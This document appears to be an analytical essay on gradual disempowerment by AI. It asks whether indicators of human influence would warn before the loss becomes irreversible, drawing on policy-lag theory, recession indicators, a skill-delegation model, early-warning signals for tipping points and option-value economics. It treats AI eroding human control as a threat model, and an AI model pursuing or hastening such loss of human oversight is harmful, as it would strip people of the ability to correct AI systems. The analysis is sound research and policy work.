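# Whether the erosion of human influence by AI would show in indicators before it became irreversible, and how automatic brakes could be set

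## The problem of timing and the terms it needs

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small, locally sensible replacements of people by AI, without a sudden takeover. Human influence is people's ability to change what economic, political and cultural systems do, including by overruling AI systems. Suppose a government publishes a yearly measure of that influence, and a law requires it to slow AI integration (the spread of AI into the work and decisions of firms, states and cultural life) once the measure falls below a set value. The set value is a threshold, the rule that ties it to a response is a trigger, and the response is a brake. The problem of timing is whether the brake can take effect before the loss becomes permanent.

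Whether indicators would reveal the erosion early enough to stop it depends on how long it runs before they show it, how long officials take to act, how long their action takes to work, and how long the erosion takes to become irreversible.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the reason to worry about permanence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to hold them. They think this dependence does more than deliberate steering to keep the systems serving people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent.

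Their economic figures show how deep the dependence goes. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and they lose influence as customers. A state that no longer needed their taxes could come to resemble a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar rents and can listen less to its citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that governments must tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their people. The paper overstates its case when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both are high-income countries. But its argument only requires that a government can become less responsive to its citizens as it depends on them less.

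Losses in one system also spread to the others. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and swaying public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Repairing one system can also weaken another. If a state supports displaced workers out of taxes on AI, household incomes recover, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another. An income indicator could therefore hold steady while political influence declined. They also expect rapid growth and apparent prosperity to hide the shift in economic power, at least in the milder version of their scenario.

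*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of the argument for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that people would not necessarily notice the erosion of their influence and coordinate to stop it, because the systems they would use to resist are under the same pressure. Eventually the ordinary means of correction may stop working, and recovery may become impossible. The argument rests on mechanisms and historical analogy. It establishes that a point of no return could exist but gives little indication of how near it is. Kulveit and colleagues hold that intervention is possible now.

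They call for metrics of human influence in each of the three systems. They list the thresholds beyond which influence is critically compromised as an open research question and propose no values for them. A year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same question. It warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority, and it calls for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment, even if only for military systems.

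### Three senses of "irreversible"

A loss can be irreversible because it is physically impossible to undo. Human extinction is the obvious example, and Kulveit and colleagues consider it a plausible end of the process they describe.

A loss can also be irreversible because the people who want to reverse it no longer have the means. They may be numerous and well fed, and still hold elections, yet be unable to change anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as requiring both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it. A low score for influence describes only the present state, so no indicator reading, however bad, can show by itself that the loss has become irreversible. Someone has to judge separately whether people still have realistic means to restore their influence.

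"Irreversible" often means only that reversal would involve more expense and disruption than people will accept. Suppose a tax office has replaced its caseworkers with AI. It could recruit and train new ones, but that would take several years, create a backlog and be expensive, so it probably won't.

Ecologists meet the same ambiguity. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes collapses that may be "difficult or impossible to reverse on management-relevant timescales", which covers both those that people lack the means to reverse and those that would cost too much to reverse. *Detecting shifts in nonlinear dynamics using Empirical Dynamic Modeling with Nested-Library Analysis* gives some examples. Seaweed turf replaced Australian kelp forests within a few years, and the kelp showed no sign of recovery after the climate stress eased. Nitrate in the River Thames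 rose sharply and stayed high despite sustained efforts to reduce it. Kelp could in principle grow there again, but removing the cause of its loss was not enough to bring it back. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

The sense of irreversibility that matters most for a brake on AI integration is the loss of means. "Point of no return" here means the state beyond which people cannot restore lost influence with the means they still have. As dependence on AI deepens, reversal takes more resources while people control fewer, so a reversal that is difficult but possible in one decade may be impossible in the next.

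The climate paper *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) distinguishes a tipping level from a point of no return. The tipping level is the amount of climate forcing (the push that greenhouse gases and other factors give to the planet's energy balance) that leads to a given consequence if it lasts long enough. The point of no return is a state of the climate from which the consequence follows even if the forcing then drops. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, the forcing can exceed the tipping level for a while without disaster if it comes back down before irreversible change begins. If the same holds for AI, a society could maintain a level of AI integration that is unsustainable in the long run and still recover. How long it could do so depends on how slowly institutions and skills decay, which nobody has measured.

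### The timing condition

Call the available time W. It runs from the moment when a fall in influence first stands out from the ordinary noise of the indicator to the point of no return. Three delays use it up. The measurement lag (M) passes before published figures show the fall, the decision lag (D) before someone orders the brake, and the effect lag (E) before the brake stops the decline. The brake works only if

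W > M + D + E.

The sum on the right is the total lag. Milton Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, similarly divided the total lag of economic policy into the time officials take to recognise the need for action, the time they then take to act, and the time the action takes to have an effect.

Suppose a government compiles an index of human influence for each calendar year and publishes it nine months after the year ends, so a fall that starts in January becomes public 21 months later. Parliament then needs 12 months to respond, and the brake takes another 24 to have an effect, which makes the total lag 57 months. If the erosion takes six years (72 months) to go from the first detectable fall to the point of no return, the government has 15 months to spare. If ministers wait for a second year's figure to confirm the fall, the margin shrinks to three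 months.

Automatic rules shorten some of these delays but not others. In Friedman's proposal, tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise automatically when people lose income. This removes the recognition lag, and good administration can make the action lag negligible, but he thought that "little if anything can be done" about the lag between action and effect. A trigger keyed to a published index would save less time than his scheme, because someone must first collect, process and release the data, whereas his taxes and transfers respond directly to each person's income. In the invented example, an automatic trigger would save the 12 months in parliament but none of the other 45 months.

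The effect lag can be the longest part of the delay. The Atlanta Fed (2022), a regional bank of the US central bank, reports that interest-rate changes take about one and a half to two years to have their main effect on inflation. A central bank can decide in an afternoon, but Cagan and Schwartz observed that a long lag between action and effect can cancel out the advantage of acting quickly. Friedman also warned that if the effects come late and at unpredictable times, a stabilising rule may push in the wrong direction and add to the fluctuations it was meant to dampen.

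The decision lag is a particular problem when erosion is gradual. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines governments that keep providing emergency relief to sectors in visible collapse while failing to address the slow decline of human participation. The paper is speculative and set around 2049, so it is not evidence of how governments will behave. But it does give a reason to fix a trigger in advance, since a slow decline may never become the most urgent item on the agenda.

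The terms of the inequality also depend on one another. If people need influence to impose a brake, then losing it lengthens D and E just as W is running out. A ministry that has lost its own experts takes longer to judge an alarm, and a state that depends on AI revenue has less reason to act on it. Assuming that today's lags will hold would therefore overstate the time available.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

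How much of W remains when the alarm sounds depends on the kind of indicator. Economists who track recessions sort their statistics by timing, and the 2001 *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* from the Conference Board, which compiles the best-known US business cycle indexes, gives examples of each type. Housing permits are a leading indicator because builders apply for them before they hire and buy, so permits tend to turn before the economy does. Employment is a coincident indicator, which moves with the economy. The average duration of unemployment is a lagging indicator, which turns after the economy does. An older list from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Indicators of Business Expansions and Contractions*, similarly notes that long-term unemployment trails the total unemployment rate and so has only "confirmatory value".

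A lagging indicator can still be useful when the harm is reversible. Recessions end, for example, and late confirmation helps to date them. But if the harm can become irreversible, a lagging indicator may only show it after it is too late to reverse.

Leading indicators give limited time to respond. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023) puts the average lead of the Leading Economic Index, a composite of ten series, at around seven months. That is enough for a response that works within weeks, but not for one that needs two years. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of methods for anticipating ecological collapse, stresses that some systems shift without the usual statistical symptoms beforehand, so more data would not help. The review also gives the general reason for the timing condition, which is that when a response takes long to implement compared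 with the speed of the damage, recognising a shift as it happens may be too late, and managers may need to predict it.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fire when it isn't needed (a false alarm) or fail to fire in time (a missed alarm). For a given indicator, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, because harmless and dangerous falls look alike at first. A threshold close to normal values catches dangerous falls early but also causes many false alarms. Setting the threshold further from normal, or requiring the fall to persist, reduces false alarms but leads to more missed ones.

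The Conference Board examines an old rule of thumb that three consecutive monthly falls in the leading index signal a recession. Its handbook's table lists 13 such runs between 1959 and 1999 (the text gives 12), and four of them were false alarms. Requiring four consecutive falls removes two of the false alarms, but it also removes every warning of the recessions that began in 1980 and 1981.

Even the looser rule's successes look worse after accounting for the measurement lag. The handbook lists four of the runs as coming immediately before a recession, but it dates each run by its first month. The rule needs three months of falls, and until 2001 each month's figure typically came out about five weeks after the month ended. On that timetable, the public would have received the signal in all four cases only after the economy had peaked.

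Better information can reduce both errors. The handbook's preferred rule requires a deep fall in the index and a decline in more than half of its components. It signalled all six recessions from 1960 to 1990, with one clear false alarm and two borderline ones, but in 1981 and 1990 the signal came just as the downturn began.

*Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) reported that the Conference Board projected a recession starting around the turn of the year. In September 2023 the Board's updated depth-and-breadth rule still signalled a recession, and in its release on the December figures the Board expected output to shrink in the middle of 2024. The newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes reported in February 2024 that the Board had withdrawn its forecast after 23 consecutive monthly falls in the leading index, with the coincident index at a record high. Late that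 year, Clifford (2024) in *Fortune* quoted Northern Trust's chief US economist, Ryan Boyle, as saying that the familiar recession signals had "really failed us during the past two years".

Economists had refined these indicators over decades and had half a dozen recessions to learn from. A measure of human influence would have no past case of the event it is supposed to predict, so nobody could count its false and missed alarms beforehand. A needless brake would give up some of the benefits of AI and make the next alarm less credible, while the damage from a missed alarm may be irreversible. That favours an early threshold, though how early depends on how often false alarms would trigger the brake and how much harm each would do.

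### Evidence without a direct test

No known law or agreement contains a trigger tied to human influence as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that humanity, unlike a firm or an army, has no defined locus of authority and no deliberately designed control loop. No body is therefore obviously responsible for the indicator or for applying the brake. Direct measurement is also at an early stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for what it calls "situational disempowerment" in real conversations between people and AI systems, and distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A change in the number of such conversations might not show whether voters or workers still have any influence over the systems around them.

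The evidence on timing is therefore indirect. Formal models can show under what assumptions a warning would come before an irreversible loss, and current data can show which aspects of influence are measurable and how late the figures arrive. Automatic rules in monetary policy, bank regulation, climate policy and unemployment insurance have sometimes triggered on time, sometimes late and sometimes not at all, but societies have recovered from most of the kinds of harm these rules guard against.

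## Dynamic models of irreversible loss and the warning they give

How much warning a society would get depends partly on how it loses influence. If influence falls in step with growing use of AI and returns when people use less of it, an indicator only has to be reasonably prompt. But some systems have two stable states. They stay close to one while conditions slowly worsen, then shift quickly to the other. Like the Australian kelp forests, they do not recover when the old conditions return.

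### A model with two stable states

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, a preprint from an electrical engineering department in South Korea, built a model of this kind for AI. It has two variables, both between 0 and 1. H is human capability, as a share of full competence. D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI (it has nothing to do with the decision lag D of the previous section). A constant K gives the AI's capability on the same scale as H. The equations are

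dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first term of the first equation describes learning, at a rate α. People learn faster when they already know something (H + ε), more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H), and only on the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn. The second term describes forgetting, at a rate β, in proportion to how much people delegate.

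In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI is better than people (K greater than H), and γ sets how strongly people respond to the gap. The last term represents social pressure, with strength δ, where D̄ is the average delegation of everyone else. The factor D(1 − D) makes delegation spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again when few tasks remain to be delegated. In the simplest version, everyone behaves alike, so D̄ equals D.

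As long as K is below 1, the system is bistable, meaning that it has two states to which it returns after small disturbances. In the autonomous state, people have full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the dependent state, they have no capability and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). A saddle lies between them, a point where the system could rest but from which the slightest push sends it towards one state or the other. A dividing line runs through the saddle, and the side a society starts on determines where it ends up, so two societies with the same AI can finish at opposite extremes. With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and K = 0.85, the saddle is at about H = 0.94 and D = 0.09.

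The model therefore shows hysteresis. If regulators cap the AI's capability, K, after a society has become fully dependent, the society stays dependent, because that state is stable at every value of K, including zero. In the model, people would therefore delegate everything even to a useless machine. This odd result comes from the social-pressure term, which can only increase delegation.

### How long recovery takes

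Park and colleagues argue that dependence is practically irreversible because people relearn so slowly from near zero. If H = 0 and someone removes the AI (D = 0), the first equation reduces to dH/dt = αε, which is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per time unit with the paper's values. At that speed, covering the whole scale would take 1/(αε) = 2,000 time units, and the supplement gives about 2,000 units to reach H = 0.5. They conclude that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

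But the speed does not stay at 0.0005. Once H has reached 0.01, the factor H + ε has doubled, and learning goes twice as fast. With D held at zero, the equation has an exact solution for the time needed to climb from nothing to H:

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

For H = 0.5 this gives about 92 time units. In the paper's own sensitivity analysis, recovery takes 77.8 units for the same ε, which also contradicts the 2,000. So 1/(αε) describes the first steps of recovery and overstates the full recovery time about twentyfold. Forgetting is also not dramatically faster than recovery, since capability halves about every 23 units under full delegation.

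The paper fits its forgetting rates in sessions, weeks or months depending on the skill, so the length of a time unit is not fixed. If a unit is a month, 2,000 units are about 167 years and 92 units are less than eight years.

Delegation, then, makes the dependent state hard to leave. The figure of 92 units applies only if people delegate nothing, so somebody must have forced D to zero and kept it there. With the baseline values, capability levels off at only about 0.4 if people still delegate half of their tasks, and it stays near zero if they delegate more than about five eighths. The point of no return, in the sense of lost means, would come when nobody could force people to stop delegating any more. The model has no variable for that power, since H measures only skill, which people can keep after losing the power to act on it.

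### The threshold near 0.85

Park and colleagues ran simulations to find where the collapse begins. Each run followed 100 people, with random variation, over 200 time steps, and they did 50 runs for each of 50 values of K. The AI was unavailable in 5% of the steps. Average capability (H) at the end stayed above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. The fall is steepest near K = 0.85, where raising K by 0.01 lowers H by about 0.12.

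In the equations, the autonomous state remains stable up to K = 1. The paper attributes the earlier collapse to chance fluctuations that carry people across the dividing line, but the starting point matters at least as much. The simulated people start near H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, and at K = 0.85 the printed equations take them to full delegation even without noise. In the supplement, a population that starts at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 keeps nearly full capability at values of K well above 0.85. The threshold therefore depends on how much people have already handed over when the AI arrives. It also depends on a "scope" parameter, the share of tasks that AI can do, which the paper sets at 0.7 but includes in neither equation.

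In the same noiseless run, human capability rises from 0.80 to about 0.83 over the first ten or eleven time units, then falls back to 0.80 by about unit 18. By then, people already delegate more than half of their tasks. A skills test would have shown improvement while the society was moving toward full dependence. In this model, the share of delegated tasks gives earlier warning than human skill does.

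Braking after the threshold recovers only part of the loss. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. The 92% gain in preserved capability reported in the abstract is correct, but people still end up with less than a third of full competence. A 40% requirement raises final capability to 0.528. Frequent AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to practise. If the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, capability ends at 0.346 instead of 0.127.

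One objection is that people who delegate one skill to AI can spend the time they save on another. In a version of the model with two skills, people who put all the saved time into the second skill end with slightly more total capability than they started with, but only if the AI is good at the first skill and poor at the second. If the AI is good at both, both human skills collapse.

### How well the evidence supports it

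The paper measures K for real systems by dividing an AI's benchmark scores by those of human experts and averaging over four tests: general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the bar exam. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57. GPT-4, as released in March 2023, gets 0.86, which is past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 of April 2025 gets 0.96. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces its K to 0.83, in which case GPT-4o crossed the threshold in May 2024. As the authors acknowledge, benchmarks may overstate what a system can do at work, so the threshold may not have been crossed yet. A collapse that takes decades would not be visible yet, so the lack of one since 2023 does not refute the model. But because it is unclear whether the threshold was crossed years ago, it cannot be used as a trigger.

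The main empirical test uses school mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model uses each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation and explains 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. Two more flexible models fit more closely (96.1% and 98.1%) but need 16 and 30 parameters, so the three-parameter model scores better on a criterion that penalises complexity. The fit is correlational, and the authors say that these data cannot establish causality. Internet access is also a distant proxy for delegating work to AI. Scores differ far more between countries than they change within one, so a close fit across the whole panel is weak evidence that the model describes the decline correctly.

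The paper's other calibrations fit one forgetting rate to one observed loss in each field. For example, students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower on exams without it, and 19 experienced endoscopists found 21% fewer precancerous growths without AI after they had worked with it. A good fit is guaranteed because one adjustable rate can always be made to match one number. The calibrations support the claim that skills fade with disuse, but the two stable states remain what the paper calls "a model-derived hypothesis". To test it, researchers would need to take AI away from people at different levels of dependence and see whether those past some level fail to recover.

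The other formal model comes from *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, the speculative paper about governments that attend only to visible crises. The model tracks the capacity of institutions to contest what AI systems recommend. Each year that capacity shrinks by 8% times the share of decisions delegated, and by a further 9% if the institution leaves it unused. At these rates, rebuilding the capacity becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years. Faster erosion shortens this to 8 to 12 years, and slower erosion lengthens it to 40 to 50.

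The paper presents the point of irreversibility in all three cases as a robust finding, but it follows from the equation, which has no term that lets capacity grow back. Capacity therefore eventually falls below any threshold. The rates come from studies of subjects such as prison privatisation and organisational forgetting. A check against the US federal budget does not support the results, because it equates $150 billion of "prevention" spending in 2007 with 86% of a budget that was then about $2.7 trillion. The range of 8 to 50 years reflects the author's assumptions about decay and is not a sound estimate of W, the time available for a brake.

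### Critical slowing down

Neither model locates the threshold precisely enough to guide decisions. Researchers in ecology and climate science, who face the same problem, have looked for a sign that a system is close to tipping that they can use without knowing where the threshold is or how the system works. Their main candidate is critical slowing down.

In a simple model, random events push a quantity away from its usual level, and it returns at a rate λ. After a time Δt, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of any disturbance remains. This fraction is also the correlation between successive readings taken Δt apart, called the lag-one autocorrelation. The variance of the readings is proportional to 1/λ, because slower recovery lets disturbances accumulate. As a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, λ falls towards zero, so each reading resembles the previous one more closely and the fluctuations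 get larger.

If the recovery rate λ falls from 1.0 to 0.1 a year, the autocorrelation between successive annual readings rises from exp(−1) = 0.37 to exp(−0.1) = 0.90, and the variance grows tenfold. The time a disturbance takes to fade by half rises from about eight months to about seven years.

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Scheffer and colleagues, brought these ideas together in *Nature* in 2009, and ecologists hoped that such signals would give managers time to react. Park and colleagues propose monitoring AI-dependent skills in the same way, but in their own model, delegation would probably give a clearer warning. Near the autonomous state, a temporary rise in delegation fades at a rate of γ(1 − K), which drops from 0.25 at K = 0.5 to 0.075 at K = 0.85, so delegation data would show the slowing. A dip in capability recovers at a rate of about α = 0.05 whatever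 K is, so test scores would hardly show it.

### Tests of the signal

Early studies mostly looked at systems that researchers knew were about to tip, so they revealed little about false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured both kinds of error. They fitted two models to each of three records, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold. Then they generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked how well rising variance distinguished the two groups.

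| Record | Data points | Crashes caught if 5% of stable systems set off an alarm | False alarms if the signal must catch 90% of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5% | 81% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

An alarm that went off at random in 5% of cases would catch 5% of crashes, so rising variance did no better than chance for the two real records. A more demanding method, which tests which of the two models explains the data better, caught 61%, 34% and 100% of the crashes at the same false-alarm rate. That is encouraging for long records, but the method had an advantage because the artificial data came from the models it was comparing. The paper calls its set-up a best case for both approaches, because every crash in it was of the kind that produces slowing.

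In a companion paper, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed how historical cases mislead. They simulated populations under constant conditions, so that nothing was pushing them towards a threshold, and picked out 266 that had died out by chance. Many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation just before they died out. A population that crosses a threshold by chance does so through a run of steps in the same direction, and such a run looks like slowing down. Anyone who searched the histories of failed states or hollowed-out institutions for warning signs would be misled in the same way, unless they also examined the ones that survived.

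In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested warning indicators on temperature readings from ten beehives in northern Italy, five that collapsed under a mite infestation and five that survived. They scored each indicator by how often it would rank a collapsing hive as more endangered than a surviving one, where 0.5 is chance. In daily data, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With readings every 20 minutes, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. Average temperature did better, scoring 0.57 in daily data and 0.66 with the more frequent readings. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but simulations also suggested that the warning would come too late. One year of simulated data gave no lasting signal, and even with frequent sampling one took about 1,600 days to emerge, while an infested colony can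 collapse within one or two years.

The models of bee colonies in that study contained the kind of tipping point that produces slowing, yet slowing failed to separate the doomed hives from the healthy ones. The average did separate them, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone designing an index of human influence, because a level is much easier to track than a change in fluctuations. But a level gives warning only if it falls before the tipping point. In the deterministic version of Park and colleagues' model, capability in the autonomous state stays close to 1 until that state disappears.

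### The Atlantic forecast

The most prominent use of critical slowing down concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, which carries warm surface water north and keeps western Europe mild. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated the date of a collapse. They used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in for the circulation, because instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004. Variance and autocorrelation had risen above their earlier range from about 1970 onwards. Assuming that conditions were moving towards the threshold at a steady pace, they calculated that the circulation would collapse around 2057.

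The preprint gives a 95% range of 2034 to 2128. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) reports the published range as 2025 to 2095. The upper limit moved by 33 years between versions by the same authors, so the date depends a good deal on method.

Their method also has a long measurement lag. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated variance over 50-year windows and dated each result to the middle of its window, so measuring the rise they date to 1970 required data up to 1995. In their simulations, the increase in variance becomes detectable in a window centred about 47 years before the threshold. That window runs for another 25 years, so an observer would have about 22 years of warning. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (2014), Boulton, Allison and Lenton found up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after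 about 550 years of monitoring.

Critics disputed both the statistics and the physics. A 2024 reply by Ben-Yami and colleagues, cited in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025), is titled *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated the circulation's collapse in a detailed climate model and found that the statistical signals changed with the period analysed. They proposed monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded from this measure that the real circulation is heading for a tipping point. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* used salinity data from the same region to estimate a 59% chance of collapse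 before 2050, plus or minus 17 percentage points.

By contrast, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* that the circulation weakened but never stopped completely in 34 climate models under extreme warming or extreme inflows of fresh water. It continued because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface.

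Whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is approaching a tipping point is still disputed. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is. In the simulation described in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend in the same place since 1993, which the paper treats as indirect evidence that the circulation is weakening now. In June 2026, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* described the evidence as mixed. Warning indicators are consistent with an approaching tipping point, but recent work has found new stabilising mechanisms. None of the current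 generation of climate models shows an abrupt collapse this century, though the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change no longer has high confidence in that finding.

So scientists have 150 years of monthly data on a system whose physics they understand fairly well, and they still have not settled whether it is about to tip. Much of the recent progress has come from signs specific to the mechanism, such as salinity or the path of a current, and people can use these signs only if they know how the system works.

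### Short social series and transitions without warning

An index of human influence would be annual, or quarterly at best, and would start with no past data. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculate how long a record has to be from the condition that, for 95% confidence, the change must exceed 1.96 times the combined standard errors of the earlier and later estimates. In the worked case above, where λ falls from 1.0 to 0.1 a year, establishing the rise in autocorrelation takes about 25 annual values from before the change and 25 from after it. Establishing the rise in variance takes about 100 of each. If λ has only halved, establishing the rise in autocorrelation takes about 200 of each.

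Monthly figures cut the 25 years only to about 17, because when disturbances take years to fade, each month's figure is mostly the same as the last. An annual index that began in 2023 would reach its 25th value in 2047, and it would still lack a baseline from before the spread of AI. For practical purposes, short social data series cannot show the signal. Waiting for better data usually has some value, but here the signal becomes clear only when the system has nearly lost its ability to recover.

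Even a long record would miss some transitions. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) distinguishes three ways a system can tip. Conditions can worsen until the old state is no longer stable, which produces slowing beforehand. A random shock can push the system out of a state that is still stable. Or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up, although it would have coped with the same change at a slower pace. The last two can happen without any slowing beforehand.

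AI integration could produce either. A fiscal crisis might lead a government to replace an entire department within a year. If AI takes over work within months but people need years to retrain, they may lose skills and positions that a slower transition would have preserved. On Park and colleagues' measure, K jumped from 0.57 to 0.86 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, too fast for the slow approach that the theory requires.

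There may also be no tipping point. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review, cites a large meta-analysis in which threshold-type responses to small changes were rarely detectable, and notes that varied and adaptable systems may respond gradually. Gradual disempowerment may work the same way. A smooth decline gives no slowing-down signal, but it shows in the level of a well-chosen indicator. People can act earlier if they do not wait for a statistical sign of collapse.

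### Crossing a threshold and coming back

*Target atmospheric CO2* allowed for a temporary overshoot of the tipping level, and in 2019 Ritchie and co-authors worked out how large and how long an overshoot a system can survive. They considered the standard kind of tipping point, in which a stable state and a saddle merge and vanish. Just past the threshold, the stable state no longer exists, but the forces on the system are still weak, so it drifts away slowly. If conditions return to the safe side soon enough, the stable state reappears and the system settles back into it.

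The largest safe excess over the threshold is inversely proportional to the square of the time spent above it. The simplest equation with this relation is dx/dt = r + x², where r is the amount by which conditions exceed the threshold. If r rises and falls along a parabola, the system survives as long as the peak of r times the square of the time above the threshold stays below 4.

Suppose a society could exceed a safe level of AI integration by 8% for three years without irreversible loss. Doubling the time above that level cuts the allowable excess to a quarter, so the society could exceed it by 2% for six years, or by 32% for 18 months. In the invented example of the previous section, an automatic trigger cut the total lag from 57 months to 45. If the time above the safe level equals the lag, that reduction allows a peak excess about 60% larger.

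Ritchie and co-authors applied the inverse-square relation to the climate in 2021. They found that slow systems such as ice sheets can tolerate an overshoot lasting many decades, while fast ones such as monsoons can tolerate much less. Random shocks also reduce the tolerable overshoot, because a system just past its threshold is easy to tip. The relation applies to one kind of tipping point and need not hold for the one at K = 1 in Park and colleagues' model, which is of another kind.

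A safe overshoot also requires a cause that can be reduced. Emissions can fall, and over time so can the warming effect of some gases. The capability of AI systems is unlikely to fall once firms have released them, so a society past the threshold would have to delegate less to AI when delegating is more attractive than ever.

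## Economic models of acting before the harm is known

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so a government that slows AI integration early must do so before it knows whether the harm is real. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, originally for projects such as building on wilderness. Their models show that waiting can be quite valuable, but only if the missing information arrives without anyone having to take the risky step.

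### The value of waiting

A project passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that this test omits the value of waiting when a project is irreversible and more information is expected. Waiting lets the decision-maker use that information before choosing whether to go ahead. The OECD calls this quasi-option value, defined as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

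Suppose adopting an AI system yields 10 a period for two periods, but with probability 0.3 it proves harmful in the second. The government then withdraws the system and gets 0 for that period if adoption is reversible, or gets −40 if it is irreversible. A government that waits gets nothing in the first period, learns at the end of it whether the system is harmful, and adopts only if it isn't.

| Choice | If harmless (0.7) | If harmful (0.3) | Expected value |
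|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, reversible | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Adopt now, irreversible | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Wait for the news | 10 | 0 | 7 |

If adoption is reversible, there is no reason to wait. If it is irreversible, adopting now has an expected value of 5, so it would pass an ordinary analysis. Waiting is worth 7, which is 2 more, because it gives up a certain 10 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 12 in the second. Without the news, waiting would be worth nothing, because adopting blindly in the second period has an expected value of −5 and the government would decline. The quasi-option value is therefore 7.

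In this example, waiting is the better choice whenever the probability of harm exceeds 25%, while an ordinary analysis would approve adoption up to 40%. If the news reveals only some of the harmful cases, however, the government will sometimes adopt a harmful system after waiting. Waiting is then better than adopting now only if the news reveals more than five in six harmful cases. An indicator that misses many harmful cases may therefore fail to justify delay, even though it provides real information.

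Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied all-or-nothing choices or benefits that grow in proportion to the investment. The irreversibility effect needs further conditions to hold in more general cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails if people are very unwilling to give up consumption now for more later.

### When only use reveals the harm

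In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) called Arrow and Fisher's assumption "independent learning", because the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. For AI, this would mean that laboratory tests or more years of research reveal the harm.

If the harm shows only when people use the system, the result reverses. A government that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. It declines to adopt, so waiting is worth 0. Adopting now is still worth 5, even though it is irreversible, so adopting now is again the better choice.

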